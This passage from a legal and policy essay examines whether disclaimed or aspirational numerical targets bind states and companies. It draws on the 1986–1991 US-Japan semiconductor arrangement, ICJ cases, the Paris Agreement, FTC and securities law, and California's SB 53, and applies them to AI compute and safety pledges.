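- **Does the disclaimer restrain the stronger party?** The Japanese negotiators thought not. If they were right, a cautious government should refuse even a soft number, and the ambition that supporters of review hope for will not appear.
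- **Can inspection exist without obligation?** Review needs information that the parties may prefer to keep to themselves. Skeptics doubt that anyone who refuses to be bound by a figure will let outsiders check it.
- **Can outsiders measure compute well enough?** Without a reliable measurement, reviewers have nothing to review and a stronger party has no clear shortfall to punish. The skeptics would then be right about AI even if they were wrong about defense budgets.
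- **Do parties meet such figures?** Frequent misses would not by themselves refute the case for review, since stretch goals are supposed to be hard to reach. It would be more damaging if parties met their targets only when they had already planned to do what the targets required.

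## Does the disclaimer decide the legal status between states?

A disclaimer usually settles whether a state has a legal duty to reach a figure, but not always whether the rest of the document is binding. A figure can also have legal consequences even if no state has a duty to reach it.

### The test for a treaty

Article 2(1)(a) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is "governed by international law". The definition applies to an agreement "whatever its particular designation", as quoted in *Unratified Treaties, Unilateral Declarations and Modus Vivendi*. A memorandum or a press communiqué can therefore be a treaty, and a document headed "agreement" may not be one. ASIL's *Treaties as Binding International Obligation* notes that oral agreements also bind states under customary law, although their terms are harder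 to prove.

Courts decide whether an agreement is "governed by international law" by asking whether the states meant to create legal rights and duties. Some scholars have argued that a purely political commitment is a fiction and that every commitment between states is legal, in which case no disclaimer could work. Gautier, in *What distinguishes a legally binding agreement from a non-legally binding instrument?*, answers that international practice clearly recognizes non-binding agreements.

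Governments rarely admit afterwards to an intention that hurts their case, so courts infer it from the text and the circumstances.

### How the International Court infers intention

In May 1975 the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey met in Brussels to discuss their rival claims to the Aegean seabed. They issued a joint communiqué stating that they had "decided" that the International Court of Justice should resolve the continental shelf question. Greece sued the next year, arguing that the communiqué entitled either country to bring the case alone. Turkey denied that the communiqué was a legal agreement.

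In *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf* (1978), the Court accepted that a communiqué could be a binding agreement, even an unsigned one. It then looked at the wording and at what the two governments had been discussing. Turkey had wanted to negotiate the terms of a joint submission, and nothing in the communiqué showed that it had given up that condition. The Court concluded that the prime ministers had not committed themselves to let one side sue without the other, and that it had no jurisdiction. It reached this conclusion even though the communiqué used the word "decided", a much firmer verb than anything Japan accepted about its chip market.

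The result was different in *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994). In December 1990 the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia, which was mediating, signed minutes of a meeting in Doha. The minutes provided that if mediation had not settled the territorial dispute by May 1991, the parties could take it to the Court. Bahrain argued that the minutes were only a record of negotiations. Its foreign minister stated that he had never meant to conclude a legal agreement, and that Bahrain's constitution didn't allow him to make one about territory that took effect on signature.

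The Court held that the minutes were a treaty because they listed commitments that the governments had accepted, instead of just summarizing a discussion. The minister had signed that text, so his private intention didn't matter, and he could not later claim that he had agreed only to a "statement recording a political understanding". A government that wants a figure to be non-binding therefore has to say so in the text.

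*Somalia v. Kenya* (2017) concerned a memorandum of understanding, a title that many governments reserve for non-binding texts. In the 2009 memorandum, the two countries agreed not to object to each other's submissions to the UN body that examines claims to the outer continental shelf. It also provided that they would agree on their maritime boundary after that body finished its work. When Somalia sued over the boundary, Kenya argued that the memorandum was a binding agreement to settle the matter by negotiation, which would have taken the case outside the Court's jurisdiction. Somalia replied that its parliament had rejected the memorandum.

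The Court agreed with Kenya that the memorandum was a treaty. It took the clause on entry into force as a sign that the memorandum was binding, and parliamentary approval was not required because that clause made signature sufficient. But the Court read the sentence on the boundary as leaving other ways of settling the dispute open. Although the treaty was binding, that sentence did not impose the duty Kenya saw in it, so the Court allowed the case to proceed.

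American negotiators avoid the phrase "entry into force" in texts they want to keep non-binding, and write that the document "is to come into operation" instead. Under the State Department criteria in the U.S. Coast Guard's *Enclosure (1) to COMDTINST 5710.3*, precision is also a sign of a binding agreement, because vague undertakings provide no standard for judging performance. A figure with a defined base and a deadline is therefore more likely to look like a legal duty than a promise to "improve access", so negotiators who want to include such a figure without creating a legal duty have more need of a disclaimer.

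### Promises by one state alone

A state can also bind itself without any agreement. Australia and New Zealand sued France in 1973 over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. While the cases were pending, the French president and his ministers publicly announced that the 1974 series would be the last in the atmosphere. France was not taking part in the proceedings and had asked for nothing in return.

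In the *Nuclear Tests* judgments (1974), the International Court of Justice held that France was legally bound by its public announcements that it would stop atmospheric nuclear tests. A public declaration creates a legal obligation if the state making it intends to be bound, even if no other state accepts the declaration. Because France now had a duty to stop, the Court found that the claims by Australia and New Zealand left it nothing to decide, and it did not rule on whether the tests had been lawful.

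The Court added that it would read such statements restrictively where they limit a state's freedom of action. A government that declares "we will not permit any training run above 10^26 operations" might therefore bind itself, but one that "aims to keep" runs below that size probably doesn't. A disclaimer like the one from 1991 would further weaken the argument that a government is bound, since it is direct evidence against an intention to be bound. The rule applies to states, so a company's announcement does not create an international obligation under it.

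Whether diplomatic notes have legal effect can still decide whether one state owes another money. Rwanda claimed at least £60 million in further payments under an asylum agreement that the United Kingdom later abandoned. In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award* (2026), the tribunal considered notes that the two governments had exchanged on November 13 and 14, 2024. A majority found that Rwanda had agreed in them to forgo the payments due in April 2025 and April 2026, according to Arab News' *Britain will not have to pay Rwanda millions over asylum deal*. In *Dissenting and Separate Opinion*, Abdel Wahab (2026) examined the notes under Article 13 of the Vienna Convention, by which an exchange of documents makes a treaty only if the documents provide for that or the states otherwise agreed that it would.

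### The Commission's draft conclusions

The International Law Commission is trying to clarify the line between binding and non-binding agreements. Its Drafting Committee settled five draft conclusions in May 2026, and the full Commission provisionally adopted them on June 5 (International Law Commission, *Daily Bulletin*, 2026). On July 27 it adopted, with amendments, the chapter on the subject in its annual report. The conclusions' stated purpose is to provide "elements of clarification". They do not create rules for states or change each government's own drafting procedures.

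Santalova, who assisted the Commission's Russian member, prints the proposed and adopted texts side by side in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* (2026). Under draft conclusion 3, a non-legally binding agreement is a written agreement that "as such" creates no rights or obligations under international law. The words "as such" allow for indirect effects. Fife cites a non-binding agreement that helps a court interpret a treaty, and notes that such an agreement can also have binding effects under a participant's domestic law.

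Under draft conclusion 4, legal status depends on the participants' intention, which they may state expressly. If they haven't, an interpreter has to weigh the relevant elements as a whole, case by case. The Commission has not yet listed those elements, but its special rapporteur on the subject, Mathias Forteau, is due to propose them in 2027.

Draft conclusion 5 deals with disclaimers, and members disagreed about it most. Forteau had proposed that an express statement by all the parties "is sufficient" to identify their intention. The adopted version covers only statements that an agreement is not binding, and calls them "normally sufficient". Some members wanted such a statement to create a presumption that the agreement was non-binding. Others objected that this would let governments freely attach a disclaimer to a text whose other clauses appeared to create legal duties.

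Suppose two governments agree to keep training runs below 10^26 operations and declare the text non-binding, but also provide that an arbitral tribunal will decide any dispute about compliance. The arbitration clause suggests that they meant to be legally bound, which contradicts the disclaimer. Under the "is sufficient" wording, the disclaimer alone would make the text non-binding. Under the adopted wording, a tribunal could ask why the governments wanted a legal remedy for breaching a text that was not law. Such contradictions occur, and Santalova reports a comment that people without legal training often draft these texts.

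Members also disagreed about documents that are partly binding. Forteau argued that a single binding provision turns the whole agreement into a treaty. Louis Savadogo, who leads the Commission's work on piracy, pointed to two codes of conduct, the Yaoundé Code and the Jeddah Amendment, that are expressly non-binding except for one provision each. Forteau promised to deal with such cases in the commentary.

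Several states were wary of this work. According to Forteau (2025), in *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements*, Israel rejected draft conclusions and preferred a plain report, while Malaysia opposed model clauses because standard wording could limit states' flexibility. Their worry is understandable, because governments use these agreements partly to avoid legal scrutiny, and lawyers could use a list of elements that point to binding force to argue that an agreement is binding.

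### What the 1991 formula denies

The 1991 disclaimer applies only to the 20 percent figure. Draft conclusion 5 concerns texts that rule out legal force for the whole agreement, so it doesn't cover this disclaimer.

Governments can disclaim a whole document, as they did with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. Thirty-five countries signed it and declared their determination to act on it. But *The Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements* recounts that they also asked Finland to send the text to the United Nations as one "not eligible for registration" under Article 102 of the UN Charter, which covers the registration of treaties. The American and Japanese negotiators could have included a similar statement but did not.

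The 1991 arrangement as a whole was probably binding. It replaced an exchange of notes worded as a binding agreement, gave both governments specific tasks and ended the remaining American sanctions. The title "arrangement" is weak evidence against this, since governments often use it for non-binding texts, but the 1986 agreement had the same title. Bartl reports that critics such as Clyde Prestowitz doubted the new text would work because it had no enforcement measures, but many treaties have none either, so their absence doesn't show that the text was non-binding.

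The disclaimer of one sentence is only weak evidence that the negotiators thought the others had legal force. It was also meant, for political reasons, to stop American officials from calling the figure a promise, and it would have served that purpose in a non-binding document too. Members of the Commission likewise warned against inferring binding force merely from the absence of a general disclaimer.

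The status of the figure is clearer than that of the arrangement. However a tribunal classified the arrangement, the weak verbs and the disclaimer would have made it very difficult to read the figure as a duty to reach 20 percent. On Forteau's view, the text would be a treaty containing a non-binding figure. Savadogo's examples suggest it could instead be a mixed document, but the figure would still have no legal force.

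The figure could still have mattered in a dispute about the related duties. If the Japanese government had privately told companies to limit foreign chips to 15 percent of the market, the United States could have cited the 20 percent figure as evidence of what both sides understood better market access to mean, but the breach would have been that instruction rather than the missed target.

The United States could also act under Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974, which covers foreign practices that violate a trade agreement and, in Bartl's summary, those that are merely "unreasonable", including restrictions on market access. So US law did not require the government to show that Japan had broken a legal promise before it imposed tariffs in 1987. Whether those tariffs complied with international trade law is a separate question.

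### The 1988 GATT panel

A dispute over the same chip trade shows that a government measure can break the law even if nobody is legally required to follow it. Besides the market-share provisions, Japan had agreed in 1986 to prevent its companies from dumping chips (here, selling them below cost) in the United States and other countries. The European Economic Community complained that this raised chip prices for European buyers, who had no part in the deal. When the GATT Council took up the complaint in April 1987, the American delegate called the arrangement "strictly bilateral", according to SUNS (1987), but was willing to accept a panel if the United States was "in the dock" too.

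The Community relied on Article XI of the GATT, which prohibits restrictions other than duties, taxes and charges on exports as well as imports. Japan answered that it had not restricted anything. Its trade ministry, MITI, had asked companies not to export below their own costs, but Japan said that no law obliged them to comply and that companies that kept their prices up were acting in their own interest. This was administrative guidance, an informal request that companies have reasons to follow.

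The panel's report, *Japan – Trade in Semi-conductors*, started from the wording of Article XI, which covers "other measures" without limiting them to laws or regulations, so a measure's legal status was not decisive. Japan had also weakened its own case in an earlier dispute over farm products, where it argued that administrative guidance was a governmental measure so that the guidance would qualify for an exception.

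Not every polite request is a restriction, however, so the panel set two conditions:

- There must be reasonable grounds to believe that companies had sufficient incentives or disincentives to follow the non-mandatory measure.
- The operation of the measure must depend essentially on government action or intervention.

If both conditions were met, the panel reasoned, the measure differed from a mandatory one only in form.

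The Japanese system met both. SUNS (1988) lists the practices the panel found inconsistent with Article XI. MITI asked producers and exporters not to sell below company-specific costs. Exporters had a statutory duty to report export prices, and the government systematically monitored each company's costs and prices. It also used supply and demand forecasts to impress on manufacturers the need to keep production at appropriate levels. A company that undercut the others knew the ministry would see it, and the panel thought this encouraged strong peer pressure. The system would not have worked without the ministry's requests and data.

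The panel also found that MITI's checks, which had delayed some export licenses by up to three months, were a restriction in themselves, because a license that takes so long is not automatic. It recommended that Japan bring its measures into line with the GATT, and the member countries adopted the report on May 4, 1988. *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring* (Raghavan, 1989) reported that Japan announced in March 1989 that it would collect export prices only after the goods had left. Japan could then no longer use the price data to hold up a shipment.

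The Community argued that Japan's efforts to increase foreign chip sales favored American companies, contrary to the most-favored-nation rule. The panel rejected this complaint about market access because the Community had not persuaded it that such discrimination occurred. It did not hold that a non-binding target is exempt from trade law. If the evidence had shown that Japanese officials steered orders to American suppliers ahead of European ones, calling the 20 percent figure only an "expectation" would have been a poor defense.

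A disclaimer matters more in the treaty cases than in the panel report because the legal tests differ. A court deciding whether a document is a treaty looks at what the governments intended, and a disclaimer is good evidence of intent. A trade panel deciding whether a government has restricted exports looks at what the measure does, which a disclaimer hardly shows. Suppose a government informally asks its chip makers to sell no more than 100,000 AI chips a year to some country, and the companies know that the same officials decide their export licenses. The request would probably meet both conditions. The government would then need an exception, such as the one for national security, because the limit being voluntary would not be a sufficient defense.

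### The ban on voluntary restraints

Governments had used voluntary export restraints for years. In these arrangements, an exporting country limits its sales, usually because the importing country threatens something worse. GATT members often preferred them to the treaty's procedure for protecting an industry against imports. The Jean Monnet Program (2006) described many of them as voluntary "only in a formal sense".

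Since 1995, Article 11 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Safeguards has barred members from seeking, taking or maintaining voluntary export restraints or similar measures, whether one government acts alone or several act under an "understanding". A footnote lists export-price monitoring that protects an industry as an example of a similar measure. Governments also may not encourage companies to adopt equivalent restraints privately. Making such a commitment non-binding therefore doesn't avoid the prohibition, which applies to the arrangement itself.

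The ban fits ceilings on trade much better than targets for increasing it. A 20 percent import share, or a plan to buy $40 billion of American chips, is meant to expand trade. Other suppliers may lose sales as a result, but they would have to rely mainly on the rules against discrimination, as the Community did in 1987.

### The American duty to report

A non-binding text can also create duties for the officials who sign it. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the US executive branch to report international agreements to Congress. The Act originally covered only binding agreements, but in December 2022 Congress extended it to "qualifying non-binding instruments", with effect from September 2023.

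The State Department must report a non-binding instrument to Congress if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if the leaders of the congressional foreign affairs committees ask for it in writing. Every month, the department must send Congress the texts and explain the legal authority for each. It must also publish most of them. The law exempts instruments concluded under the authorities of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. *Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023) discusses the limits of this transparency and a possible broader definition of covered instruments.

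The duty does not make the instruments binding. Before the amendment, the Congressional Research Service (2015) wrote that political commitments "do not modify existing legal authorities or obligations". The duty does change who knows about them. It would very likely have covered the confidential 1986 letter, with its 20 percent figure, if the present law had applied then, and MITI and the American chip makers could not have counted on keeping the letter's wording from Congress. An outsider trying to check a figure needs access to the text as much as to the data.

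### The Paris Agreement's split design

The Paris Agreement (2015) is the best-known treaty that combines binding procedures with numerical targets that countries have no duty to reach. Each party "shall" prepare and submit a national climate pledge, with a new one due every five years. It must also report its emissions and the information needed to track its progress, which experts then review. But the treaty describes the pledge as one the party "intends to achieve", and requires it only to pursue domestic measures with that aim.

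Suppose a country pledges under the Paris Agreement to cut its emissions by 45 percent by 2030 but cuts them by only 38 percent. The shortfall alone doesn't breach the agreement. The country would be in breach if it had never submitted a pledge, or if it stopped reporting its emissions. A committee oversees compliance, but it may not punish countries.

Negotiators at the Paris climate conference took the choice between "shall" and "should" seriously. On the last day, American lawyers noticed that the final draft said developed countries "shall" lead with economy-wide emission targets, where they had expected "should". A binding target would probably have required the approval of the US Senate, which the Obama administration had little hope of getting. The conference changed the word to "should" before adopting the text.

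The International Court of Justice found in its advisory opinion *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (July 2025) that the Paris Agreement limits countries' discretion over what they pledge. For ten years, many governments had read the agreement as leaving the content of a pledge almost entirely to them. According to the Court, each pledge must go further than the country's previous one and reflect its highest possible ambition, and the pledges together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Countries must also make best efforts to achieve what they have pledged, under a stringent standard of due diligence. The country that reached 38 percent is still not in breach merely for missing 45, but it may be if it made little effort to meet its target or could plainly have pledged more.

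The Court got the 1.5°C figure partly from documents that are not treaties. The agreement's stated aim is to keep warming "well below" 2°C while pursuing efforts toward 1.5°C. Later climate conferences emphasized 1.5°C, and the Court treated their decisions as evidence of how the parties now understood the treaty. It concluded that 1.5°C had become their primary temperature goal. The Commission allowed for this kind of indirect effect with the words "as such".

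The opinion is itself not binding, although national courts and later tribunals are likely to give it considerable weight. Its reasoning about the pledges also depends on their place in the Paris Agreement, a treaty with a common goal and express duties of effort. A bare statement that one government "intends to" buy a quantity of chips comes with neither, so a court would have much less basis for finding a duty. But if governments put voluntary compute limits into a treaty with a binding safety objective, a court would probably ask whether the limits they chose were a serious attempt to meet that objective.

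## Can a company be held to a figure it only aimed for?

A company usually breaks no law by missing a figure it only aimed for. It can still be liable if the target misled customers, executives told investors something untrue about progress, or a contract attached a duty to the number.

### Deceiving consumers

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. In a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) explained that a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The agency doesn't have to show that the claim misled anyone. It presumes that express claims are material, and generally treats safety claims as material too.

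If a chatbot company advertises that it gives 25 percent of its compute to safety research and the true share is 3 percent, it has made a false express claim. If it only "aims to" reach 25 percent, a later shortfall doesn't make the statement false. The case is harder if the company announces the aim and then never gives the safety team a budget. The FTC will act against a statement of opinion if the speaker doesn't honestly hold that opinion, or if listeners reasonably take the statement to imply a fact. A reasonable customer would probably take an announced aim to imply that the company is trying to meet it.

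A disclaimer protects a company less than it protects a country dealing with other countries. Under the FTC's test, fine print may fail to correct a misleading headline, and a seller whose claim has two reasonable meanings is liable if one of them is false. A company that announces "25 percent for safety" and adds "not a guarantee" in a footnote might still mislead people. It also can't easily dismiss the number as puffery, the legal term for praise too exaggerated to be believed, because people take percentages seriously.

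Materiality may be a better defense. A customer who uses a chatbot for homework may not care how much compute goes to research on future models, and the company could argue that the pledge was never about the product. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, but the company could try to rebut that presumption.

### Coca-Cola and JBS

American courts have considered corporate targets mostly in environmental cases, under local consumer laws that resemble section 5. Coca-Cola had said it would make all its packaging recyclable by 2025 and use 50 percent recycled material in its packaging by 2030. Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, sued the company in Washington, D.C. According to *DC Court of Appeals revives greenwashing suit against Coca-Cola* (2024), the group alleged that Coca-Cola wasn't taking the steps needed to meet these goals.

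In *Earth Island Institute v. The Coca-Cola Company* (2024), the D.C. Court of Appeals revived a suit that a trial judge had dismissed. According to Global Relay's *DC appeals court's noteworthy interpretation of 'greenwashing' in Coca-Cola case*, the court ruled that Coca-Cola's goals could deceive consumers if the company had made no attempt to progress toward them. The court decided only that the case could go ahead, not whether the allegation was true.

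New York's attorney general sued the American subsidiary of JBS, a meat producer that had said it would be "net zero by 2040". She alleged that the group had no viable plan and had not calculated its total emissions. Kelley Drye's *JBS Settles NY AG Greenwashing Suit for $1.1 Million* reports that a trial court dismissed the complaint in January 2025, partly because words like "goal" and "ambition" are not a specific promise. The judge also noted that JBS had invested millions of dollars in groundwork and hired experts.

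The attorney general could still refile. According to Climate Case Chart's *People v. JBS USA Food Co*, she issued a subpoena and prepared a new complaint, but the parties settled before she filed it. JBS agreed to call net zero a "goal" instead of a "pledge", and to name specific steps wherever it claims to be taking action. It also paid $1.1 million toward agricultural research.

The two rulings conflict on how much the word "goal" protects a company, but they come from different courts applying different statutes, and neither followed a trial. They are easier to reconcile on whether the company tried to meet its goal, since the New York judge saw evidence of effort and Earth Island alleged there was none. "We aim for" is therefore a good defense for a company that tried and missed its target, but much weaker if it never tried.

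### The White House commitment and the FTC inquiry

The September 2026 White House accord on AI safety controls has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out. Some lawyers and policy analysts think section 5 of the FTC Act could provide one. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023) made this argument about an earlier set of White House pledges. The FTC can act against a company that breaks a public promise, even a voluntary one. It has brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with Privacy Shield and its predecessor, voluntary programs for transferring Europeans' data to the United States.

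The article concedes that the 2023 pledges left "wiggle room" and that most of the FTC's privacy cases end in settlements. Because of those settlements, judges have tested the theory less often than you would expect from the number of cases.

The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the same reasoning to the 2026 accord and counts the threat of FTC action among the accord's strengths. It also asks who would decide whether a company's controls are "robust", whether a good audit would protect a company from a lawsuit, and what penalties the government could impose. It worries that these gaps give the executive branch too much discretion.

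The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception under section 5. It must first obtain an order against the company, and it can seek civil penalties if the company violates that order. Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 after the FTC alleged that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser while already under a privacy order. Such an order could make a voluntary commitment legally binding on the company it names.

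In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the US committee that screens foreign investment objects that the companies "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls, which nobody could prove false. The objection is weaker against the accord's closing line, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A signatory with no controls would have trouble defending that line, but one with weak controls could argue about what "robust" means. That argument would be harder to make if the accord had set a number.

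The FTC could still bring such a case under its current priorities. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* finds that the agency has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues false claims about them. A broken safety pledge would be closer to a false claim, although it concerns the company's conduct rather than its product.

The FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026, the day after the accord was signed, that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over risks to consumers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reports that the agency had opened the investigation that summer, so it can't have begun as enforcement of the accord. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, noted that the agency had not said whether it had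 found any violation.

On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for evidence before a possible lawsuit. An agency spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). According to one unnamed source quoted by Curi (2026) in *Scoop*, each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. Neither report mentions a numerical pledge. Curi also reports that a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same day for allegedly misleading users about its chatbot's safety.

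Through these demands, an agency may be able to check a figure that the public can't. If the FTC suspected that a company had invented its safety share, it could demand the company's unpublished usage logs.

### What investors can sue over

American securities law prohibits false or misleading statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. In 1995 Congress, worried that shareholders were suing whenever a forecast went wrong, created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements, including plans and objectives. It protects a company in a private lawsuit if the company labeled the statement as forward-looking and gave meaningful warnings about what could cause a different result. Even without adequate warnings, the shareholders lose unless they prove that the speaker knew the statement was false.

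The safe harbor doesn't apply to lawsuits by the Securities and Exchange Commission, to initial public offerings, or to companies that don't yet file regular public reports. A privately held AI developer accused of misleading investors about a target would therefore need another defense, such as arguing that the statement was puffery. Courts usually dismiss claims over puffery like "industry-leading safety", because reasonable investors don't rely on it.

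*Wochos v. Tesla*, which the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit decided in 2021, concerned Tesla's target of making 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017. Tesla said that year that it was "on track" to meet the target. It made only 260 of the cars in the third quarter, after forecasting more than 1,500. Shareholders alleged that executives had known the target was impossible because Tesla had not finished building its automated production line.

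The court held that the target was a forward-looking statement and that the safe harbor protected it. The shareholders argued that "on track" was different because it described the present. The judges disagreed, because anyone who announces a goal implies that the company can achieve it from its current position. If that implication were enough for a lawsuit, the safe harbor would protect almost nothing. A statement must assert something more concrete about the past or present to fall outside the safe harbor.

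The same court had dealt with such a statement in 2017, in a case against the software company Quality Systems. Executives had combined growth forecasts with claims about the company's current sales pipeline. The court ruled that the safe harbor did not cover the claims about the pipeline, and that warnings about the future could not make up for a false statement about the present.

A listed company is therefore safest saying "We aim to give safety research 25 percent of our compute by December." Saying "We are on track for 25 percent" is riskier, since another court might find more factual content in it than the Ninth Circuit did. Saying "We have already reached 18 percent and are on track for 25" is riskiest if the true share is 6 percent, because the company's own logs would disprove the 18 percent figure, whatever happened in December.

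### Forecasts and letters of intent in contracts

A stated volume binds a buyer if the contract requires the buyer to take it. Companies often avoid that obligation by signing a letter of intent, which records the terms they expect to agree on later, or by giving the supplier a forecast. As with treaties, courts mainly look at what the parties intended, as shown by their words and conduct. But a document that doesn't require the parties to complete a deal can still have legal effect if they have promised to negotiate in good faith.

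SIGA, an American drug company, was held liable after it departed from the figures in a non-binding term sheet. It had drawn up the term sheet for a license with another company, PharmAthene, in 2006, with "Non Binding Terms" printed on its pages. Later contracts obliged them to negotiate a license in good faith in accordance with those terms. SIGA's drug then became more valuable, and it asked for $100 million up front instead of $6 million. The Delaware Supreme Court found in 2013 that SIGA had negotiated in bad faith, and in 2015 it upheld damages of $113 million. Although the term sheet was not binding, its figures showed how far SIGA had departed from its contractual duty to negotiate in good faith.

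A purchase forecast can also have limited legal force. In 1980 American Bakeries agreed to buy "approximately three thousand" units for converting vans to propane, "more or less depending upon requirements of Buyer". It then bought none. In *Empire Gas v. American Bakeries* (1988), a federal appeals court held that the estimate was not a minimum, so the buyer could order far fewer units, or none, if it had a good-faith business reason. American Bakeries had given no reason, and the court upheld an award of about $3.25 million against it.

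Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, the buyer in a contract like this also can't demand a quantity unreasonably disproportionate to the estimate. Between businesses, an "estimate" of 3,000 is therefore a loose maximum, not a minimum. The code would cover a contract to buy chips, but not necessarily one to rent time on them.

A take-or-pay clause removes most of this uncertainty. The buyer promises to pay for a minimum quantity, whether or not it uses that much. For example, an AI company might expect to rent 100 million chip-hours a year at $2 each and agree to a take-or-pay minimum of 80 percent. If it uses only 50 million, it owes $160 million, including $60 million for chip-hours it never used. If the 100 million were only a forecast, it would owe $100 million. The clause doesn't force the company to run the chips, so even a binding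 minimum guarantees the supplier's revenue but not the amount of computing.

OpenAI and the chip maker Nvidia used much softer wording for one of the largest compute deals. On September 22, 2025, they announced a "letter of intent" to deploy "at least 10 gigawatts" of Nvidia systems. They said that Nvidia "intends to invest up to $100 billion" in OpenAI as the systems are deployed, and that the first phase "is targeted" for the second half of 2026.

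The announcement sets a minimum for power capacity and a maximum for investment, and neither is firm. Nvidia said only that it intended to invest, and in November 2025 it warned shareholders in a quarterly report that it might never reach a definitive agreement. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, said in early 2026 that the $100 billion was "never a commitment". The companies did not publish the letter, so outsiders can't tell whether it contains a binding duty to negotiate like the one that cost SIGA $113 million.

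### The European rule on future claims

Under a 2005 European directive on unfair commercial practices, a company that advertises that it follows a code of conduct can be liable for breaking a commitment in that code, but only if the commitment is "not aspirational but is firm and is capable of being verified". A company that only aimed for a figure could therefore escape this rule, though the general ban on misleading consumers would still apply.

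Under Directive 2024/825, which has applied since September 27, 2026, a company that tells consumers about its future environmental performance must have clear, objective, public and verifiable commitments. It must set them out in a detailed and realistic plan with measurable targets, deadlines and resources. An independent expert must check progress regularly, and consumers must be able to see the findings. A claim that doesn't meet these requirements is misleading if it is likely to affect what the average consumer buys.

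The directive requires an advertised target to be checkable but doesn't make it binding. Companies don't have to set a target, and missing one isn't an offense in itself. A cloud company that advertises "carbon-free data centers by 2030" and reaches 90 percent could comply if its plan was realistic and the expert reported the shortfall. A company that reaches 100 percent could still have broken the law earlier by advertising the goal without a plan.

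Companies can also avoid the cost of checking by not announcing targets, and some probably will. The directive covers only environmental claims to consumers, so it would apply to an AI company's promise about clean electricity but not to one about compute for safety research.

### California's SB 53

The main duties in California's AI safety law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must follow it. The developer largely chooses what the framework requires. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

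The act also prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 is stricter than the European directive in requiring developers to do what their frameworks say, though it is weaker on checking. A developer must describe how it uses outside evaluators, but the act doesn't require an independent expert to verify the whole framework and publish the results. Whistleblower protections partly make up for this, since employees can report violations that outsiders would not see.

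The act could make a compute share binding, though it doesn't require a developer to set one. If a developer writes in its framework that it "will reserve 20 percent of compute for safety research", it would have a legal duty to do so until it changed the framework. If it writes that it "aims to reserve" 20 percent, missing that figure would probably not violate the act by itself. A cautious developer therefore has a reason to write "aims to" or to leave the number out.

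## Does the disclaimer hold in politics? The 20 percent chip share, 1986 to 1996

By the mid-1990s the Japanese government had concluded, like a cautious AI developer under SB 53, that it was safer to leave the number out. It had argued with the United States over the 20 percent chip share for a decade and had faced tariffs because of it. This dispute is the main evidence for the view that a stronger party will enforce any figure it can check, even if the text disclaims any guarantee. However, the tariffs came in 1987 and the disclaimer only in 1991, which complicates the evidence.

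### Dumping and market access

American chip makers took two complaints to Washington in 1985. The first was that Japanese firms were dumping memory chips. A slump in computer sales had created a worldwide glut, and the price of a common type fell from about $3.00 in early 1984 to $0.75 by mid-1985. Most American producers stopped making such chips.

The other complaint was that Japan bought too few foreign chips. In June 1985 the SIA, the chip makers' lobby, gave the US government its evidence for this, which Irwin (1996) sets out in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*. In 1984 American firms had 83 percent of chip sales at home and 55 percent in Europe, but 11 percent in Japan. Japan had removed its formal import quotas in 1975, yet the American share had stayed near 10 percent since.

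Economists in the Reagan administration, where Irwin worked in 1986 and 1987, were not persuaded by the SIA's argument. The SIA had named no current Japanese rule that kept foreign chips out. Its figures could also be explained by American and Japanese firms each selling best at home, with American firms doing well in Europe because they had factories there. Japan's heavy demand for consumer-electronics chips was another possible reason for the low American share in Japan.

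Bartl traces the 20 percent figure to a study by the consultants Finan and Associates, which also estimated that American firms would have 24 to 40 percent of an open Japanese market. The target was below that range. Sales data could show whether foreign firms had reached 20 percent, but not whether an open market would have given them that share.

The dumping complaint gave American negotiators their leverage. In March 1986 the Commerce Department announced preliminary duties of up to 188 percent on one type of memory chip, and the final rulings were due at the end of July. In May the House of Representatives voted 408 to 5 to recommend retaliation if Japan did not agree to open its market. The two governments settled shortly before midnight on July 30.

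### A number in a secret letter

MITI, the Japanese trade ministry, first tried a narrower promise. According to Irwin, it reportedly offered to guarantee American suppliers 20 percent of the chip purchases of Japan's five largest users by 1990. The SIA refused because that would have raised the American share of the whole market only to about 13 percent. The actual result was similar. In 1989, when the five major electronics firms had reached 20 percent, the foreign share of the whole market was still below 14 percent.

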